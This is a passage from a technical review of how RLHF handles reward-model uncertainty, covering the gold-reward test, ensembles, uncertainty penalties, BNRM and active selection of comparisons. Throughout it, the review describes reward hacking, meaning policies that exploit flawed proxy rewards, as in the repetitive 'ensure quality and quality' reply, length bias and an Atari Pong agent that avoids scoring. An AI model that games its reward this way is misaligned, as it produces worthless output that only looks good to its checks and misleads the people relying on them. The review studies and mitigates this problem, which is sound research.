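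They proved that, with high probability, this policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times $f$ times the same norm for the best policy. The comparisons therefore need to cover the features of the best policy, but not those of every bad one. They also constructed a problem with four actions in which the action with the highest maximum-likelihood reward falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They showed that, when coverage is good enough, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

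The theorem compares pessimism with maximum likelihood, so it doesn't contradict the case for the posterior mean. If the prior is right, the posterior mean gives the best average result. Pessimism bounds the loss for any true reward within the model's assumptions, which is more useful to someone who doesn't trust the prior. But pessimism can't help if the comparisons never tested what makes the best reply good. In the two-feature example, quality and length always rose together, so the bound is useless if the best reply is short and excellent.

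Zhu and colleagues penalise uncertainty about the policy's average reward, whereas most practical methods penalise each reply separately. Suppose half of a policy's replies are excellent and of average length, with features (3, 0), and the other half are padded, with features (0, 3). Each reply's reward has a standard deviation of 2.33. The policy's average features are (1.5, 1.5), and its average reward has a standard deviation of only 0.97, because if length matters less, quality probably matters more. Penalising each reply separately ignores this offset, and ignoring it is sensible only if good replies in some conversations can't make up for bad ones in others.

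The theory gives better guidance about the shape of the penalty than about its size. If rewards can range from -5 to 5, a single factor in the proof multiplies $f$ by about 150. Zhu and colleagues add that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF serves a similar purpose, although it ignores how much evidence supports each reply's score.

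## Does accounting for reward uncertainty prevent over-optimisation?

In most published experiments, penalising uncertain rewards delayed or prevented the fall in true quality. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the approach works on today's much larger models. A penalty also guards only against errors where the estimated uncertainty is high.

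### The gold-reward test

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would mean collecting new judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a reward model in the place of the judges. Most later experiments follow their design:

1. Choose a reward model, usually a large one, and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold model.
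2. Use the gold model to label pairs of replies.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels.
4. Optimise a policy against the proxy, and record both models' scores as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

Yang and colleagues give an extreme example of over-optimisation from a policy they trained for too long. The prompt asked for a company that gives back to its community, and the reply soon became a string of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this reply 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

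Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls along a predictable curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$
R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),
$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The slope is $a-b-b\log d$, which is zero at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$. The gold score there is $b\,d^*$. It returns to zero, the reference policy's score, at $e$ times that distance. A policy whose KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak has therefore lost everything it gained.

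The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, and gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

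Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias is not enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and that later research has often ignored how far a given dataset allows a policy to move. An accurate posterior would help to determine that limit, and could do so separately for each reply.

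### Why the gold score falls

Ordinary random errors don't make the true reward fall. In the earlier best-of-n example, where the errors had the same normal distribution as the true rewards, the winner's true reward kept rising as the number of replies grew. A few replies with very large errors are enough to make it fall instead.

Suppose the proxy scores ordinary replies perfectly, and their rewards have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reply in a thousand is gibberish, which has a true reward of −3 but a proxy score of 10. The table gives averages for the reply that best-of-n sampling selects.

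| Replies, $n$ | Chance of gibberish among them | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | −3.0 |

Testing the proxy on a few hundred ordinary replies would probably have revealed nothing wrong. An uncertainty penalty fixes the problem if it lowers the gibberish's score below those of the best ordinary replies. When $n$ is 100, this requires a penalty of about 7.5 points.

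The gold-reward test favours such penalties. Its labels come from the gold model, so the proxy's errors come from having too little data or too small a network, and uncertainty estimates are meant to detect the effects of limited data. Real preference data also contain annotators' mistakes. If annotators systematically prefer a confident tone, collecting more of their comparisons reduces the reward model's uncertainty about rewarding that tone, and a gold model trained on their choices would reward it too.

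### Ensembles and shared errors

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to ensembles. It compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. All three can reduce over-optimisation, according to Yang and colleagues, but they protect against different errors. The next table shows how each method scores the gibberish reply, with five reward models and a penalty of 0.1 times the variance. The best of 100 ordinary replies, on which the members agree, scores about 2.5.

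| Members' scores for the gibberish | Mean | Mean minus penalty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives 10, four give −3 | −0.4 | −3.8 | −3 |
| One gives 30, four give −3 | 3.6 | −18.2 | −3 |
| Four give 10, one gives −3 | 7.4 | 4.0 | −3 |
| All five give 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Averaging is enough when one member makes a moderate error. When that error is large, the gibberish gets the top mean score, so Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a conservative rule. Reinforcement learning makes large errors more likely to matter because it searches for replies with a high combined score. Taking the lowest score works as long as one member is right. The variance penalty can fail when most members share the error, because the mean stays high and the disagreement is too small for the penalty to offset it.

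No rule helps in the last row, and even the separately pre-trained ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues were vulnerable to such shared errors. The title of their 2023 paper states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If longer replies usually win in the preference data, every member can learn to reward length, and then their agreement about a padded reply is not evidence that it is good.

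### Making the members disagree

Separate pre-training also takes a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sought diversity with less compute by training five low-rank adapters on one language model. They added a term to the loss that pushes the adapters apart. The term stacks the adapters' $A$ matrices and rewards a high nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values) relative to the overall size of the stack's entries. This measure is higher when the adapters respond to different directions in the network's internal values than when they are copies of one another.

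The researchers tested the method on two tasks. For summarising Reddit posts, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the reward model about 350 million, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled all the comparisons. For answering questions, the policy and the reward model each had 7 billion parameters and learned from human preferences. The gold model for that task had only 3 billion parameters, but it was trained on more extensive data, including the collection from which the reward model's comparisons came. A bias in those comparisons could therefore raise the scores from both the reward model and the gold model.

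On the summaries, the uncertainty from ordinary adapters rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. That made it hard to tell good replies from those of over-optimised policies, whose divergence was roughly 50 to 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually throughout training. Policies trained on the mean reward of the diverse adapters still over-optimised. In an experiment with four random seeds, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean removed the fall in gold score. Both policies used the same kind of ensemble, so this is good evidence that the penalty itself caused the improvement.

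The full method also beat ordinary RLHF by a wide margin on both tasks, and on summaries it reached a higher gold score at a lower KL divergence. This comparison is less informative because ordinary RLHF used a single reward model. However, Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can discourage good replies merely because they are unusual.

The spread is harder to interpret as a posterior. The ranking loss applies to the average of the five scores, so the comparisons constrain only that average, and the individual scores can differ in ways that cancel out. How much they differ then depends largely on the diversity term, whose strength the engineer chooses. The reported calibration errors concern the predicted probabilities rather than the spread, so they don't settle whether the spread can be read as a posterior. They also range from 0.48 to 0.52, which would be very large for ordinary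 calibration errors. The paper's formula appears to group pairs by the gap in score between the chosen and rejected replies. If so, the model ranks either all or none of the pairs correctly in almost every group, and a model that gave every pair a probability near 50% would have an error of about 0.5.

### Twelve thousand replies per prompt

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace-LoRA reward model, the 70-million-parameter proxy described earlier, on replies from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They drew 12,500 replies for each of 1,000 prompts, so they could test best-of-n sampling at much larger values of n than a user would normally choose.

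They did not need new samples for each value of $n$. If the $N$ replies to a prompt are sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the reply in position $i$ wins a random draw of $n$ replies with probability

$$
\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n},
$$

because the other $n-1$ must come from the $i-1$ replies below it. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for that $n$. The estimate becomes noisier as $n$ grows, and at $n=12{,}500$ it depends on one reply per prompt.

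With a single reward model and no penalty, the gold score began to fall at large $n$. Penalising uncertainty improved the score considerably. Penalties based on the standard deviation and on the variance performed about equally well, though the variance may have been slightly better at smaller $n$. An ensemble without a penalty also clearly beat the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved its results further. The ensemble and the penalty therefore seem to correct partly different errors.

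The paper's results section covers only best-of-n sampling, although its conclusion also claims the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty. Best-of-n is a gentler test than reinforcement learning. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, gives 8.4 for 12,500 replies, and Yang and colleagues note that this is an upper bound. More importantly, best-of-n can only return a reply that the reference policy wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's probabilities, so the policy can learn to routinely write text like the "quality and quality" paragraph, even if the reference policy would almost never have produced it.

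### Penalising the policy's average reward

All the penalties so far apply to each reply separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) penalised uncertainty about the policy as a whole, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had done in theory. Its method, AdvPO, treats the network's representation $z$ of a reply as fixed and considers every set of last-layer weights within a distance $f$ of the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. It then trains the policy against whichever set is least favourable to the policy.

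Let $g$ be the average representation of the policy's replies minus that of some reference replies, which can be good human answers or the outputs of the supervised model. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the policy's average advantage by $\delta\cdot g$. If the distance is $\sqrt{\delta^\top M\delta}\le f$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$
\delta\cdot g\;\ge\;-\sqrt{\delta^\top M\delta}\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}\;\ge\;-f\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},
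$$

and some $\delta$ reaches this bound. The worst-case objective is therefore

$$
\hat\theta\cdot g-f\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),
$$

which has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic objective and is likewise less cautious than penalising every reply separately.

The matrix $M$ records which representations appeared in the preference data:

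$$
M=\lambda I+\sum_i\big(z_i^+z_i^{+\top}+z_i^-z_i^{-\top}\big).
$$

This formula sums over individual replies, whereas the Laplace formula for a linear head sums over the differences between paired replies. The distinction matters for features that both replies in a pair share. If every reply in the data is polite, politeness counts as well covered in $M$, even though no comparison tested whether people value it. The resulting uncertainty measures how familiar a reply is, which helps to spot gibberish but misses some of what the comparisons left undetermined. Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with a theorem about infinitely wide networks.

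In practice, the estimated uncertainty tracked the proxy's errors fairly well. With a gold model of 13 billion parameters and a proxy and policy of 7 billion each, it rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened during PPO. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to match the proxy in total size, was less reliable, especially on summaries, and using five such models did not help. Ordinary PPO over-optimised on both datasets, whereas AdvPO kept the policy at a small KL divergence and a high gold score.

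The researchers then trained reward models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies' replies. The table gives AdvPO's win, tie and loss percentages.

| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference replies | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO, same uncertainty penalised reply by reply | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
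| PPO, three-member ensemble with penalty | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference replies | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its large lead on summaries came from the reference replies. It led PPO by 57 points there, but by only 16 when PPO also had the reference replies. The drop is surprising because subtracting a reference reply's score from a fixed reward does not change which policy is best. The subtraction may just have made training more stable.

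The percentages are multiples of half a point for dialogue and one point for summaries, which suggests about 200 comparisons for dialogue and 100 for summaries. With 100 comparisons, a 16-point margin has a standard error of nearly 10 points. The uncertainty penalty's remaining advantage is plausible but not firmly established, although it appears on both datasets.

### Changing the reward model instead of adding a penalty

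A more recent approach gives the policy a different reward to maximise. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a paper from ICML 2026, build the reward from 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative:

$$
r(x,y)=\sum_{k}\theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge0,\quad\Phi_k\ge0 .
$$

Here $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in a reply, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor across all replies. The model, called BNRM, has a prior that favours values near zero for both. This prior is meant to make each reply activate only a few factors, and to give almost no weight to factors that reflect accidents of the data, such as length.

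The language model reads the reply and outputs a distribution for each $\theta_k$. Training maximises the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence of these distributions and the weights' distributions from the prior. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model this way took only 1.3% longer, whereas an ensemble would have required several models.

Every factor can only add reward, so the model cannot subtract points for a fault. One of the factors that Duan and colleagues describe responds to refusals and other mishandled safety questions. It was strongly active for a reply that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Annotators had rejected that reply, but the factor still raised its score. The better reply can score higher only by activating other factors more.

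BNRM ranked replies more accurately than a standard reward model. The table gives results after training on 40,000 comparisons. InfoRM is a rival method that limits how much information about a reply reaches the reward.

| Base model | Reward model | Held-out comparisons | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 2B | InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
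| Gemma 2B | BNRM | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Standard | 74.5% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | InfoRM | 73.9% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BNRM | 77.2% | 87.8% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

The prior may have had little to do with these gains. Duan and colleagues set its coefficient, $\eta$, to 0.00001. When the likelihood is averaged over comparisons, Bayes' rule gives the prior on the shared weights a coefficient of one divided by the number of comparisons, or 0.000025, which is fairly close to $\eta$. But the prior on each reply's own factors should have a coefficient of 1, so it was about 100,000 times too weak in training. Making $\eta$ ten times smaller left RewardBench accuracy for Gemma 2B about the same, at 72.7%.

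The improvement could come from the non-negative design or from the higher learning rate. BNRM trained at five times the baselines' learning rate in these experiments and at ten times in a larger one. A higher rate would also tend to produce the faster learning that Duan and colleagues report, with BNRM reaching 71.75% accuracy after a quarter of a pass through the data while standard reward models struggled to reach it in one and a half passes.

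### Length and best-of-n sampling

The clearest sign of reduced bias comes from the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs good replies with worse ones that are longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the standard reward model and 0.123 for BNRM, so length accounted for about 24% of the variation in the standard model's scores and 1.5% in BNRM's.

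Accuracy on the same pairs improved much less, from 33.6% to about 36%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. BNRM still scored the longer, better-formatted and worse reply higher in nearly two pairs out of three, so a policy could still raise its score by imitating those replies. The correlation across many different prompts can be low even when a reward model strongly favours the longer reply within each pair, and training uses the comparison within a prompt.

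BNRM also did better in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 replies per prompt. For Gemma 2 2B, the standard reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, while the gold model rated them lowest. However, the gold model was trained on the same preference collection as the proxies. If that collection favours long replies, the gold model probably does too, and the test would not detect the bias that BNRM is meant to remove.

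### Reinforcement learning with BNRM

For reinforcement learning, Duan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter BNRM built on a Skywork reward model. The BNRM's accuracy on RewardBench was 93.6%, compared with 93.1% for the Skywork model. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following.

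The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the untuned policies, but these figures don't match the individual scores printed above them. The next table compares the printed averages with averages recalculated from the eight scores.

| Reward model used in PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, printed | Recalculated | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 62.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
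| Best of five alternatives | 63.9 | 68.6 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
| BNRM | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |

On the recalculated averages, BNRM gained 7.5 points on the first policy and 0.2 on the second, where four of the five alternatives beat it. Only BNRM's printed averages match the scores in the table. The other printed averages could include a ninth, low-scoring benchmark that the table omits, but the paper doesn't give this explanation.

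Even the gain of 7.5 points comes almost entirely from two benchmarks. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on the reading test RACE. The average gain on the other six was 0.6 points. PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it more probably changed the form of the answers so that the scoring program accepted them. None of the eight benchmarks compares a rising proxy score with true quality, so at best they test over-optimisation indirectly.

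Judgements of whole replies are more relevant to over-optimisation. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the BNRM-trained Llama policy's reply better in 50% of cases and the untuned policy's reply better in 22%. Two experts then judged 50 randomly chosen pairs of replies without knowing which policy had produced each reply.

| Judge | Trained policy better | Tie | Untuned policy better |
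|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Expert 1 | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The first expert's verdicts gave the policy trained with BNRM 26 wins and 21 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second expert's gave it 25 wins and 10 losses, which is unlikely to be chance. Together, the verdicts suggest that PPO with BNRM improved the policy. They don't show that BNRM prevented over-optimisation, because the experts compared the tuned policy with the untuned one. The experts never saw a policy trained just as long with the standard reward model, which might have improved as much.

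## Which comparisons should people be asked to make next?

A penalty steers a policy away from replies whose reward is uncertain, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Asking people to compare those replies can. Annotators' time is expensive, so researchers try to pick the comparisons that will teach the reward model the most, an approach known as active learning. In standard RLHF, the language model instead samples two replies to a prompt at random, and an annotator compares them.

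### Two meanings of 50%

Asking people to compare two answers that a reward model scores about equally may teach it little, because a 50% prediction can reflect either an even split among people or a lack of data, as with the two answers about the sky. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases by predicting two labels at once. In its example, a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being a rabbit and a 50% chance of being a duck. If the drawing is ambiguous, one person's label reveals nothing about the next person's, and each of the four combinations of two labels has a probability of 25%. If the network merely lacks data, the first label shows which animal it is, and the second always matches.

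Preferences usually fall in between. Suppose half of the posterior samples give reply A a 90% chance of beating reply B, and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, but once one annotator has chosen A, the chance that a second annotator will also choose A rises to 82%.

### The value of a label

We can measure how much a label is worth by how far it narrows the posterior on average. Let $y$ be the annotator's verdict on a proposed pair, $p_r$ the probability that reward function $r$ gives to the first reply winning, and $\bar p$ the average of $p_r$ over the posterior. By Bayes' rule, a verdict changes the probability of $r$ by the factor $p(y\mid r)/p(y\mid D)$. Taking logarithms and averaging over verdicts and reward functions gives

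$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(r\mid D,y)}{p(r\mid D)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(y\mid r)}{p(y\mid D)}\Big]=h(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[h(p_r)\big],
$$

where $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a verdict with probability $p$. The left side is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over rewards, which is hard to compute directly. The right side needs only each posterior sample's prediction for the pair. It is the total entropy of the verdict minus the entropy that would remain if the reward were known.

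This quantity is the mutual information between the verdict and the reward function. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named it Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) because it is highest where the posterior samples disagree most about the outcome. The table gives its value in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Predictions of the posterior samples | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Value of a label |
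|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| All 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The third row is easy to check with a posterior over just two reward functions. If a verdict shifts their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33.

The score is also higher for questions that would resolve the ambiguity between quality and length. In the two-feature example, another comparison in which the better reply is also the longer one scores about 0.04 nats. If one reply is instead one unit better and the other is one unit longer, the outcome depends only on the difference between the weights, and the comparison scores about 0.15 nats, four times as much.

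But the score can only find disagreements that the posterior contains. If every sample ignores factual errors, a question about factual errors appears worthless.

### Early tests and redundant questions

The idea of choosing which comparisons to ask for is as old as deep-learning RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as the annotators would see, and kept the pairs on which three reward networks' predictions varied most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the variance a crude approximation and said they would ideally have used the expected value of the information from each comparison.

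The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy later reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover. A Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) suggested that Gleave and Irving's ensembles failed to beat random selection partly because the selected questions were too similar. As *BatchBALD* (2019) points out, the original method collects one label and retrains the model before choosing the next question. Retraining a large network after every label is too slow, so researchers usually take the highest-scoring questions as a batch. Ten copies of the 90%-or-10% question would then appear to be worth 3.7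 nats, but the uncertainty between two equally likely reward functions is only 0.69 nats, and no number of labels can remove more than that.

Melo and colleagues therefore added a bonus for variety. Their method, BAL-PM, chooses the pair that maximises

$$
U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(X\cup\{x\}),
$$

where $U$ is the mutual-information score from an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. The second term measures how widely the chosen prompts $X$, together with the new prompt $x$, spread across the model's representation space. (This $\beta$ only balances the two terms and is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The program recalculates the spread after every selection, so each choice makes similar prompts less attractive.

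They tested BAL-PM on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already judged, and revealed each judgment only when the method selected that pair. The comparisons covered only about 14,000 distinct prompts. In a typical batch chosen by mutual information alone, about 70% of the prompts were distinct, and the resulting preference model was no better than one trained on randomly selected pairs. BAL-PM's batches contained almost no repeated prompts, and it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well. On news articles, which were not in the training data, it needed 68% fewer. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, it still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on Reddit.

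This is some of the best evidence for active selection because the labels came from people. But Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it concerns only how well a model predicts preferences. They also warn that the bonus may favour nonsensical prompts if these lie far apart in the representation space.

### Thompson sampling

A developer who wants good replies doesn't need to know everything about the reward. Suppose the rewards of replies A and B are each about 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of C and D are each about −3, with a standard deviation of 2. Comparing C with D would reveal the most about the rewards, because theirs are the most uncertain. But neither is likely to be the best reply, so the answer would help only if it improved the reward model's estimates for other prompts.

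Thompson sampling concentrates on the contenders. It draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if that function were correct. Each option is then chosen with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes an early version for language models, in which one randomly chosen member of an ensemble writes both replies to a prompt. Double Thompson sampling uses a separate draw for each reply:

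1. The language model writes a set of candidate replies.
2. The program draws a reward function from the posterior and picks the candidate that scores highest under it.
3. It draws another reward function and picks that function's favourite, drawing again if this is the same reply.
4. An annotator compares the two.

In the example, this would nearly always pair A with B. It would also often pair the moderately good, moderately long reply from the two-feature example with the padded one, since each has a 50% chance of being better. This uncertainty is why a cautious policy avoids the padded reply, and also why an annotator should see it.

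Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, analysed how quickly such a method improves. Their algorithm draws a table of action values from the posterior, follows the best policy for that draw, and asks for a comparison with behaviour from the previous round's policy. Regret is the total amount by which both policies have fallen short of the best one. After $T$ comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors, they bound it by a multiple of

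$$
H\kappa'\sqrt{d\,T},
$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in each course of behaviour and $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate value functions. The average shortfall per comparison therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The constant $\kappa'$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry model it must be at least 4, because the logistic curve's slope never exceeds ¼, so Feng and Fu's value of 2 can't be right. If behaviour has ten steps, each worth up to one point, the gap can reach 10, where the slope is about 1/22,000. The bound is then about 11,000 times looser than it would be with $\kappa' = 2$.

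The proof also assumes that the algorithm can draw exactly from the posterior and find the best policy for any draw, and that the candidates include the true value function. Language models meet none of these conditions exactly. Feng and Fu say that approximate sampling has worked about as well in other research, but without a guarantee. Even a finite set of candidates could in general give regret that grows in proportion to $T$, because their proof must enlarge the set to include every posterior that might arise.

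### Epistemic neural networks

Thompson sampling and the mutual-information score both need many draws from the posterior. An epistemic neural network provides them by taking an extra random input $z$ and outputting $r(x,y\mid z)$, so drawing a new $z$ amounts to drawing a new reward function. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) notes that an ordinary ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the index of the member to use.

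Osband and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation, the epinet, which is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and $z$ as input, and adds a correction to the output. A fixed random prior supplies part of the correction, and training adjusts the rest. The large network runs only once, however many values of $z$ the program tries. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, a large network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, and had fewer parameters in total than two networks from the ensemble.

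The important test of a network is how well it predicts several labels together. Osband and colleagues proved that good joint predictions of this kind guarantee near-optimal decisions. They also proved that a network can predict single labels almost perfectly and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an epistemic network to choose comparisons. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidates, and ten small networks on its frozen representation scored them. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro played the annotator. The researchers tested four ways of choosing two replies:

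- taking two at random
- favouring replies with high scores from a single reward model, known as Boltzmann exploration
- taking the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the ten networks, which they called infomax
- double Thompson sampling.

Dwaracherla and colleagues judged each reward model by its best-of-100 selections, leaving the language model unchanged. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the quality that random pairs achieved with 30,000. It also needed far fewer than Boltzmann exploration, the best method without uncertainty estimates. The comparison with Boltzmann exploration is more informative, since both methods show annotators the high-scoring replies that matter in best-of-100 selection. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept gathering information that didn't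 help to find good replies.

### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers extended the approach to training the policy as well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started both the policy and the reward model from a version of Gemma, with nine billion parameters, that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. Their algorithm, information-directed exploration, works through prompts in batches of 64:

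1. The current policy writes sixteen replies to each prompt.
2. An epistemic network with 100 members scores every reply.
3. For each of the 120 possible pairs, the program calculates how much the predicted choice probability varies across the members. It sends the pair with the highest variance to the annotator.
4. After 64 verdicts, the program updates the reward model, the 100 members and the policy, and moves on to the next batch.

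Each member again combines a small trained network with a fixed random prior. All 100 share the reward model's main network, so they add well under 5% to its size, according to the paper. They learn from the same verdicts, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty due to noisy verdicts, as in the linear ensembles earlier. This matters less for choosing which pairs to ask about, because that requires only a rough ranking.

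Variance is also only a proxy for mutual information. Predictions split between 1% and 11% have the same variance as predictions split between 45% and 55%, but a label provides about five times as much information on average in the first case.

To update the policy, the program raises or lowers the probability of reply $y$ in proportion to

$$
p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon,
$$

where $p(y\succ y')$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ beats the other reply. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions. The small constant $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, turned out to be essential. Without it, the signals for the two replies in a pair cancel exactly, and performance collapsed partway through training. With it, both replies receive a slight push upwards. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version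 of the policy also avoided the collapse, but the resulting policies were worse.

These experiments used a simulator in place of human judges. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices scored the two replies, and the simulator picked the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The training set had 200,000 prompts, on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science. The same simulator then estimated how often each trained policy would beat the original model on 1,000 new prompts.

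Asghari and colleagues found that information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. They fitted curves to the results and projected that a million choices would match offline RLHF with a billion. That projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as they tested, so it is much weaker evidence than the measured tenfold reduction.

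### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty?

The tenfold figure compares two algorithms that differ in several ways. The paper also tests two intermediate versions, which help to separate the causes.

| Algorithm | Source of the replies | Choice of pair | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Original model | Random | After all the choices |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest retrained policy | Random | Retrained every 25,600 choices |
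| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random two of sixteen | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Highest variance of sixteen | After every 64 choices |

The gap between the last two rows is the best estimate of what uncertainty adds, since both algorithms learn online and use the nudge. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both online learning and uncertainty, but they show the separate contributions only as gaps between curves. The tenfold saving comes from all the components combined.

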